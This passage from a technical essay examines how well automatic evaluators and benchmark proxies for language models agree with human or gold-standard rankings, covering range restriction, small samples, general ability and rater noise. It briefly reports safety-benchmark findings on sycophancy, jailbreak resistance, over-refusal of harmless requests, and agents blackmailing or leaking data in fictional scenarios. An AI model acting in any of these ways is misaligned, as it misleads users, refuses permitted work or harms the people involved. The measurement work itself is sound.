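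*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on 180 outputs, divided the outputs into bands by the judge's rating, and correctly notes in its results table that range restriction lowers the correlations within each band. The same effect may explain part of a strange result in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which tested AI systems through both the programming interface that researchers use and the chat window that the public uses. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 on TruthfulQA but 0.07 on GSM8K. Nearly all current models solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so the systems' scores probably differed very little.

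### Pairs of similar models

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) developed a way to measure how well a metric detects small improvements and applied it to ROUGE, which scores an automatic summary by the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. Researchers had validated ROUGE on systems of very different quality, but the improvements they reported with it averaged half a point. Deutsch and colleagues computed Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differed by less than a chosen amount. Tau was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another over all pairs, but 0.08 and 0.0 for pairs less than half a point apart.

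In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu and colleagues applied the method to eight automatic chatbot evaluators, using Chatbot Arena's May 2024 leaderboard as the gold standard. Recent papers had typically reported improvements of about two points for most of these evaluators.

| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Gap under 10 points | Gap under 5 | Gap under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
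| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

MixEval combines questions from existing benchmarks so that they resemble what real users ask. Length-controlled AlpacaEval puts about 7% of all model pairs in the wrong order, but about 40% of those less than two points apart.

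A judge with the same error everywhere would show almost the same fall in tau among similar models, so the fall need not mean that the judge becomes less accurate. If the scores are roughly normal, a tau of 0.869 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.98. The 20 AlpacaEval win rates that the paper lists have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Together, these two figures give an expected tau of 0.71 for gaps under ten points, 0.48 for gaps under five and 0.22 for gaps under two, close to the reported 0.730, 0.517 and 0.196. AlpacaEval's ordinary errors are large compared with a two-point gap, so a developer whose new training recipe gains two points still cannot rely on it to confirm the improvement.

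Some of the paper's figures rest on very few pairs. Xu and colleagues omitted WildBench from most of this analysis because fewer than 15 pairs were close enough, but they don't give the number of pairs for the other evaluators. MixEval-Hard has a tau of −1.000 for gaps under 0.3 points, which means every pair was in the wrong order. That is unlikely with more than a handful of pairs. Its tau of −0.600 for gaps under 0.5 points is what one correct pair and four wrong ones would give. Even with 15 independent pairs, random ordering could give a tau anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and pairs that share a model aren't independent. The ROUGE result of 0.08 is also uncertain because it comes from about 24 pairs. The general pattern is much more reliable than any single figure because it appears for every evaluator and matches the expected effect of range restriction.

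Selecting pairs by their gap on the proxy tests whether an improvement on the proxy is real, which is what a developer wants to know. Gao and colleagues instead tested whether a proxy detects differences that people have already established, so they selected pairs by the gap in Chatbot Arena ratings. Tau fell sharply for almost every proxy they tried. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, it fell by 0.25 for models about 40 rating points apart. Noise in the human votes is unlikely to explain these drops, because they excluded any pair whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

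### The choice of reference model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by their win rates against a single *reference model*, also called an anchor, instead of comparing them with one another. A badly chosen reference can compress the range of scores. If it beats two models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, and the proxy can't separate them even if one is much better than the other.

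Xu and colleagues first tested this without an LLM judge. Using 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes, they ranked models by their win rates against each of ten opponents separately, then compared each ranking with the official one. Tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each opponent's votes were spread over dozens of other models. But the opponent with the lowest tau, a preview version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval uses as its reference, had the most votes. Among models in the top quarter, which included this GPT-4 version, its ranking still agreed with the official one better than the other nine did.

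*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with LLM judges, which used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard 2.0. Models from the middle of the ranking generally worked best as references, and the strongest and weakest worked worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with Chatbot Arena was 0.581 when the reference was Qwen3 32B and 0.324 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so about two thirds of the prompts gave no information about how the other models compared.

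The paper also calculates how many prompts a reliable comparison requires. Suppose that, on the prompts where two models get different results against the reference, the better model comes out ahead 55% of the time. To detect this with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need 617 such prompts. Since many prompts end in a tie, they need a total of 1,012 prompts with the most informative reference and 1,372 with o3 as the reference. Both totals are larger than the benchmark, so it is too small to reliably detect a difference of this size.

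Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference of middling ability relative to the models being compared. A team that cares about the strongest models therefore needs a strong reference and has to replace it as models improve.

WildBench uses three references of different strengths. Xu and colleagues report that, for models less than two points apart, tau was 0.455 with all three references and zero or negative with each one alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 11 of the 210 model pairs are that close, according to the scores listed in the paper. WildBench puts eight of them in the right order, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Three references also require three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several references, they found no consistent improvement.

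### Which models go into the comparison

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared at NeurIPS as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, examines how much the choice of models affects whether two benchmarks are judged to agree. It covers more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, with results up to January 2024. The researchers computed correlations for each pair of benchmarks over many subsets of models. Some subsets were random, and others were neighbours in the ranking, such as the models ranked third to seventh.

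Subsets of neighbouring models gave lower correlations than randomly chosen subsets, and the difference grew as the subsets shrank. Tau also varied widely across small subsets, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the comparison included. A researcher could accurately report either value, but most readers would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

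Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and also reporting the correlation within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. The group correlations are essential because a random sample alone would favour easy comparisons. Perlitz and colleagues also warn against applying the same threshold to different coefficients, since Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same pair of benchmarks.

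Their replacement for a fixed threshold is less convincing. They would accept a benchmark if its agreement with the reference benchmarks is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. If agreement were normally distributed, 84% of benchmarks would pass, however low the average was. The rule is a reasonable way to find benchmarks with unusually low agreement, but it does not show that a benchmark is accurate enough to replace another evaluation.

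A single unusual model can affect the correlation more than all the others. Suppose nine models have gold and proxy scores that are completely uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of one point, and a tenth model scores ten points lower than their average on both. Pearson's r over the ten models is 0.91. Kendall's tau is only 0.20, because it depends only on the models' rank order, not on how far the weak model is behind the others.

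Machine translation researchers met this problem years before LLM judges came into use. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 edition of an annual competition in which people rate translation systems and researchers test automatic metrics against those ratings. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the rest.

| Metric and language pair | Pearson's r, all systems | Without outliers |
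|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-2, Gujarati–English | −0.57 | 0.82 |

YiSi-2 is a metric that compares a translation with the original text rather than with a human translation. In English–German, it gave the worst system a low score, which raised its correlation with human ratings, but its scores were unrelated to those ratings among the other 20 systems. In Gujarati–English, the metrics overrated one poor system, which lowered their correlation although they agreed well with people on the rest. Leaving out outliers can therefore remove a misleading success or conceal a serious error, so it is better to report the correlation both with and without them.

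To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of these distances. They remove a system if the result exceeds 2.5. Medians are preferable here to the mean and standard deviation, which outliers distort.

"Tangled up in BLEU" questions an earlier conclusion that metrics fail on the best systems. Among German–English systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was about 1 for those ranked second to fifth but about −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. The correlation was just as unstable in small groups elsewhere in the ranking, so the data could not show that the top systems' quality was the cause.

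### How much ten models can show

The usual confidence interval for a Pearson correlation uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.9 and ten models, z is 1.47, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 2.21. Converting back gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.98 for the correlation.

| Models | 95% interval when r = 0.9 |
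|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Testing each model on more items makes its score more precise, but once the scores are stable, only adding models narrows these intervals much. Lin and colleagues computed correlations of 0.95 for WildBench and 0.91 for Arena-Hard over six models, so the intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 0.99 and 0.38 to 0.99. These correlations are not good evidence that either benchmark is better than the other.

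These calculations treat the models as independent, which they rarely are. A leaderboard may contain several sizes of one model and a dozen versions fine-tuned by other people. If a judge overrates one of them because of its style, it will probably overrate the others too. Han and Kim measured an error of this kind in GPT-6 Luna, which favors Anthropic's models.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for correlated samples. If n models come in families of m, and errors within a family have correlation ρ, the sample is equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this correction to five language models that classified software and found that they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

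If 20 models come from five families of four and ρ = 0.7, they provide as much information as between six and seven independent models, and the interval for r = 0.9 widens from 0.76–0.96 to about 0.39–0.99. The value of 0.7 is plausible but uncertain. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports median correlations between 0.68 and 0.78 for the benchmark results of related models, but a judge's errors on those models could be more or less correlated than that.

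### Choosing the best of many proxies

Researchers often try several judges, prompts and scoring methods, then keep the combination that agrees best with people. The measured correlation of that combination is on average higher than its true correlation, because it was selected partly by luck. Suppose 20 candidate proxies all have a true correlation of 0.8 and a team tests them on ten models. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show a correlation of about 0.95. In practice, candidates are tested on the same models and against the same human ratings, so their errors are related and the inflation is smaller.

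Gao and colleagues' main table alone has 96 combinations of judge, prompt set, question format and scoring method, all tested on the same 18 models. The highest Spearman correlation, 0.963, came from GPT-4o scoring each Arena-Hard answer separately. Its approximate 95% interval, 0.90 to 0.99, also contains the results of many other combinations. Some findings are more robust because they hold across most of the table, such as the advantage of Arena-Hard's prompts over AlpacaEval's.

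*GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups of people, follows the same practice on a small scale. Experts scored 100 answers, and the researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge because it had the highest Pearson correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.76, compared with 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 95% confidence interval for 0.76 is about 0.66 to 0.83, so GPT-5 may not be the best of the three. A team has to use some judge, so this uncertainty is a problem mainly for the reported correlation, which should come from answers or models that played no part in the selection.

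### Leaving out families and resampling

Removing each model family in turn and recomputing the correlation shows whether it depends on a particular family. For the 21 WildBench models, Pearson's r is 0.97. It falls to 0.95 without Google's four models, which include the weakest in the list, and changes by less than 0.01 without those from OpenAI, Meta or Mistral. The result without OpenAI's models is reassuring because WildBench's judge is a version of GPT-4. This check only detects dependence on families in the sample.

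A harder test is to build the proxy without one model family and then check how well it works on that family. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) did this for small sets of benchmarks meant to predict results on larger sets. On most of its datasets, predictions were worse for a left-out family than in ordinary cross-validation, where relatives of the test models remain in the training data. Results also varied between families. On MTEB, a collection of tests for models that convert text into numerical vectors, the selected benchmarks explained 87% of the variance for one family and 32% for another.

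*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a similar test, predicting full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. It held out one model family at a time, either Qwen (58 or 59 models) or one of four smaller families, so the training data contained no relatives of the models being tested.

Model families can also affect how researchers build a test. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, includes only questions that several models on a panel answered incorrectly. The researchers suspected that this made the questions unusually hard for other models in the same families, so they rescored each family on questions selected without its panel member. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, Meta's models gained 0.12 and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each.

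*Bootstrapping* gives an interval for the correlation without assuming that scores are normally distributed. Researchers draw a new list of models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and do the same for the items. They compute the correlation, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If they resample only the items, the interval describes uncertainty about the tested models alone. To generalize to other models, they have to resample models too, and they should draw whole families together if the list contains many related models. Resampling can't account for kinds of models missing from the original list.

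For one version of ROUGE tested on 16 systems, Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% interval for tau of −0.09 to 0.84. Researchers had been computing the metric only on the 100 documents with human ratings, although running it on all 11,490 takes very little computation. Deutsch and colleagues found that using the full set made the intervals 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other. This should also work with LLM judges, though it would cost somewhat more.

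### What evaluators released in 2026 report

Some papers from 2026 have adopted parts of this. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which offers shortened versions of benchmarks for search systems, resampled its 18 to 24 shared models 10,000 times. The intervals for its Spearman correlations with the full benchmarks run from about 0.9 to nearly 1, which is strong evidence that the shortened versions can rank models coarsely. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in the languages of the European Union and found a tau of 0.60 with Chatbot Arena over five models. The paper rightly calls this result descriptive rather than significant, because a random order of five models would produce a tau at least that high about 12% of the time.

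Other papers validate the judge on single answers instead of models. *RAVEL* (2026), an evaluation of writing, measured how often its judge and human raters preferred the same answer, using nine models' answers to each of 200 instructions. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, compared its judge with the average of two experts on 30 cases. It also had three different judges rank six models, and the rankings differed by only one or two swaps between neighbouring models. Judges that agree may share the same biases, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human rankings.

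Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, published in November, did compare rankings. Users of their platform submit a dataset and a question, then vote for the better of two complete analyses by different models. Three LLM judges decided 500 of these comparisons again, covering 12 models:

| Judge | Agreement with human votes | Spearman with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
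| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The paper concludes that replacing human voters with judges would change the ranking. That may well be true, since their tastes differed measurably: voters chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges 56.7%. But the correlations are very imprecise. With 12 models, the interval for 0.643 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the one for 0.455 from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the order of the three judges means little. The human ranking is noisy too, because the 500 comparisons are spread over 66 pairs of models, an average of about 7.6 per pair. Even a judge with exactly the voters' tastes would probably have had a correlation well below 1.

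Sun and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for their model ratings and for the differences in taste, but in the main text they report the three rank correlations without intervals. They already resample the human and judge votes together for the other comparisons, so they could add these intervals without collecting new votes.

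## When general ability explains the correlation

A proxy often correlates with a gold standard because some models are better at nearly everything. A leading model from 2026 writes better code, translates better and answers legal questions more accurately than a small model from 2023. Across a set that includes both kinds of model, scores on a coding test will correlate with scores on a translation test, even though the tasks have little in common. Testing a large and varied set of models makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but it doesn't show why the proxy and the gold standard agree.

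Let g be general ability and let x and y be the scores on two tests, all standardised to have variance 1. Each score depends on general ability plus an error of its own:

x = ag + e₁ and y = bg + e₂

If the errors are independent of general ability (g) and of each other, the correlation is a between x and g, b between y and g, and ab between x and y. When a and b are both 0.95, the tests correlate at 0.90, even though they have only general ability in common.

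Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These figures are raised by the wide range of the models' release dates, which run from 2019 to 2025 on one benchmark.

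*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of one capability, such as reasoning, often correlated as strongly with tests of another as with each other. Among models this varied, a proxy that correlates at 0.7 with the gold standard tracks it no better than a typical test of a different subject does.

### Partial correlation

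*Partial correlation* measures how closely two tests agree after allowing for a third variable, here general ability. Researchers use general ability to predict each model's score on both tests, subtract the predictions, and correlate what remains. The remainder is how much better or worse a model did than its general ability would suggest. The same number comes from the three ordinary correlations:

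r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg · r_yg) / √( (1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²) )

Suppose the proxy is a multiple-choice medical exam and the gold standard is doctors' ratings of a model's advice to patients. The two correlate at 0.90, and each correlates at 0.95 with general ability. Controlling for general ability, the partial correlation between them is (0.90 − 0.9025)/(1 − 0.9025), or about −0.03. A model that does unusually well on the exam for its general ability is therefore no more likely than other models to get unusually good ratings from doctors. General ability also predicts the ratings better than the exam does (0.95 against 0.90), so a developer who already measures general ability well gains almost nothing from the exam.

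The same 0.90 can mean something quite different if general ability is less important to both tests:

| Proxy with gold standard | Each with general ability | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A partial correlation can mislead when there are few models or when general ability is measured imperfectly. With 20 models, the 95% interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.47 to 0.43, so the exam might still add something useful. If the measure of general ability in the medical example correlates at only 0.95 with true general ability, the partial correlation rises to 0.46, because the adjustment removes only part of what the tests share.

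### The general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers usually estimate general ability with *principal component analysis*. Its first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 12 capability benchmarks and found that the first component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half the variance, with all weights positive.

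The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine 39 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models with high values tend to be good at agentic tasks (long tasks that a model carries out with tools) but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest values all belong to Claude models.

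### BenchPress

If a few numbers determine most of a model's scores, a developer can run a few benchmarks and calculate the rest. This is the strongest case for replacement. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) supports it with a method called BenchPress, using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available, and BenchPress estimates the rest.

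In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variance. However, the blocks are small. One covers 42 models on four benchmarks, and another covers six models on 13 benchmarks. Six models can differ along at most five dimensions, so two factors will explain much of the variance almost automatically. More convincingly, a standard method for completing tables predicted hidden scores best with two factors and did worse with more.

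BenchPress works as follows:

1. It converts each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75.
2. It standardises each benchmark by subtracting the mean of the known scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. It predicts each score as an overall mean, plus an offset for the model, plus an offset for the benchmark, plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values describe the model's particular strengths, and the two v values describe how much the benchmark depends on them.
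4. It starts with random u and v values. Holding the v values fixed, it finds the u values that best fit the known scores, then holds those fixed and finds the best v values, and so on. A penalty on large values limits overfitting. BenchPress repeats this from ten random starts and averages the predictions.
5. It reverses the first two steps to turn each prediction back into a percentage.

Suppose a model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, its u values are 0.5 and −1, and a benchmark's v values are 0.2 and 0.3. Standardising makes the overall mean and the benchmark's offset zero, so the prediction is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2) + (−1 × 0.3) = 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. If the benchmark's converted scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the converted prediction is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which corresponds to a score of 73%.

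| Scores available to BenchPress | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Half of each model's known scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks, any cost | 3.93 |
| Five cheap benchmarks | 4.55 |
| One score from a new model | 9.20 |
| Five scores from a new model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores from a new model | 2.57 |

For comparison, predicting the benchmark's average score for every model gives a median error of about ten points. The five benchmarks in the second row are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which cover science, broad academic knowledge, competitive programming and visual puzzles. The new-model rows come from a stricter test on 27 models. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it a few of that model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the others.

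Every row except the first somewhat overstates BenchPress's accuracy, because the calculation includes the revealed scores, which have an error of zero. The effect is largest in the last row, where ten scores are revealed. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores, so nearly half of its errors in that row are zero by definition, and its median error is 0.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 known scores, the median error fell only from 7.0 with five revealed scores to 5.7 with ten.

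Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that they chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, so the 3.93 does not estimate how well those five would work on new data. They recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes. The 4.83 is the better guide to what a developer could expect, because it was measured with scores revealed at random.

BenchPress ordered 83.8% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. These percentages are medians across benchmarks. If they applied to all the pairs pooled, the accuracy for pairs less than five points apart would be about 56%. The predicted leaderboards also recovered 72.4% of the models in the true top tenth. BenchPress can place a model roughly but is much less useful for choosing between close competitors.

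Individual predictions can be far off too. Intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide. Some of the error comes from the published scores, which developers and outside testers obtained with different prompts, settings and amounts of reasoning.

The approach does work on other data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar way of completing tables on two public collections of results. Adding information from the models' actual answers reduced the average error from 9.6 to 6.9 points on one collection and from 10.5 to 10.0 on the other. At least on the first, the answers contained useful information that was missing from the table of scores.

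### What a test adds to general ability

A developer who can already predict most of a model's scores needs further tests mainly to measure what the predictions miss. Psychologists look for *discriminant validity*, meaning that a test should correlate more strongly with tests of the same thing than with tests of other things. This is especially important for safety, because a second measure of capability is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe.

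In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues checked common safety benchmarks for this problem. They used each chat model's value on the first principal component as its capability score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher benchmark score always meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
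|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge rates the answers highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the answers | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

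Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general capability. A developer could raise scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

Sometimes a different scoring rule is enough to separate calibration from accuracy. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second (lower is better), because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with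 accuracy, while the correlation was 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something relevant to safety, since more capable models may really believe fewer falsehoods. A benchmark can also depend on capability when the correlation is negative. WMDP can't easily be used for safetywashing, because its safety score falls as models improve, but its correlation with general ability is −0.88, so general ability predicts WMDP scores better than ETHICS scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains this kind of reversal using chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor can also help someone cause harm.

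The same table helps estimate how much general ability contributes to the agreement between an LLM judge and human voters. Combining its correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with the 0.90 that Li and colleagues found between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena gives a partial correlation of 0.85. This estimate is crude because the three figures come from different sets of models, but it suggests that the MT-Bench judge and the voters have a lot in common beyond their response to general ability, perhaps including a preference for long answers.

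Later studies found that some safety tests do measure general ability. Desai and colleagues examined accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and found that it ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject also often correlated only weakly, so a developer can't assume that one can replace another.

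Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used partial rank correlations to study safety tests for AI agents. They measured general ability by averaging scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This average correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. General ability would therefore be a passable proxy for customer-service success, but choosing models by it would tend to favor those that are worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

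After adjusting for the two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so they agree on the specific trait being measured, as a proxy and its gold standard should. But with only 19 models, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

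Shared factors other than general ability can also make a correlation misleading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may agree largely because some models refuse more of everything, and adjusting for general ability wouldn't reveal this.

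### When a prediction is good enough

One could reply that a test doesn't have to measure something to predict it. Children's shoe sizes predict their vocabularies because both increase with age, so shoe size would help someone guess which of two primary school pupils knows more words. Similarly, a developer who wants a rough estimate of a model's score on a coding benchmark may not care whether a science exam measures coding.

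BenchPress is a sensible way to make many everyday decisions, such as which evaluations to run first, when a new model resembles those in the table and a wrong guess would do little harm. It can estimate which of its predictions are reliable, and the median error for the fifth it rated most reliable was only 1.83 points. If the gold standard is meant to measure broad usefulness, agreement due to general ability is not a defect.

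Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation is weak, and increasing one doesn't increase the other. A correlation due to general ability likewise weakens among models of similar ability, and it can disappear when developers improve one skill without the others. How likely it is to disappear depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so progress on one brings progress on the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

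Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but a proxy based on general ability is much safer in the first. The Claude models are some evidence for the second, though Epoch AI regards it as weak: Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and the models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A developer that specialised further could still produce a model whose coding score predicted its mathematical ability poorly, even though the two had correlated closely across all earlier models.

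The relation is probably least reliable for safety, because developers can train a model to refuse more or fewer requests without changing its general ability much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmark that best predicted each of the others. The median correlation was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.62, for a safety suite. Many of the high correlations come from very few models. Two benchmarks for office work and web search correlated at 0.99 across five models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate in a group that small and similar.

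A developer can test whether a proxy adds anything to a measure of general ability by running the gold evaluation on models whose proxy scores are well above or below what their general ability predicts. If their gold scores also differ from what general ability predicts, and in the same direction, the proxy is measuring something other than general ability that the gold standard also measures. If the gold scores follow general ability, an existing capability index would predict them as well as the proxy does.

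## Errors and disagreement in the gold standard

Noise in the gold scores lowers their correlation with any proxy, whether or not the models are similar. Five people rating the same answer seldom all agree, partly because a rater may be tired, misread the question or hesitate between 3 and 4. Errors that all the raters share are harder to notice and can raise or lower the correlation.

### Attenuation and its correction

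The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from consistent differences between the things scored, as opposed to noise. It equals the correlation to expect between two independent rounds of the same evaluation. If R_proxy and R_gold are the two reliabilities, then

r_observed = r_true · √(R_proxy · R_gold)

Independent noise doesn't change the covariance of the two scores, but it multiplies each score's standard deviation by 1/√R. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the noise in each score multiplies the correlation by √R. Statisticians call this *attenuation*.

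Suppose the gold standard has a reliability of 0.6 and the proxy 0.9. Even if both measured exactly the same quality, they would correlate at only about 0.73 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.9), and a team that required 0.8 would reject the proxy.

Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root reverses the effect, so an observed 0.60 becomes 0.82. But this figure describes a proxy without noise, and a developer has to use the actual, noisy proxy. The more relevant figure corrects for the gold standard's noise alone, which gives 0.60/√0.6, or 0.77.

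The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. Suppose the gold score is the average of five raters, each with a reliability of 0.4. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average has a reliability of 0.77, so an observed correlation of 0.60 corrects to 0.68. Someone who mistakenly uses the single-rater reliability gets 0.95.

The formula also requires the two sets of errors to be independent. If the judge and the raters both overrate long answers, that shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. If all the raters favor long answers, that shared preference also increases their measured reliability. The corrected figure therefore estimates how well the judge tracks whatever the raters consistently reward, which may not be quality.

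### Two reliable panels that disagree

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how far apart the two can be. SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries, which 16 systems wrote from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had one judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, rate them too, and calculated across individual summaries how well its ratings correlated with each panel's average ratings.

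| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Reliability of experts | Reliability of crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Correcting for the crowdworkers' noise raises their highest correlation only from 0.07 to 0.08. A better judge didn't help either. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

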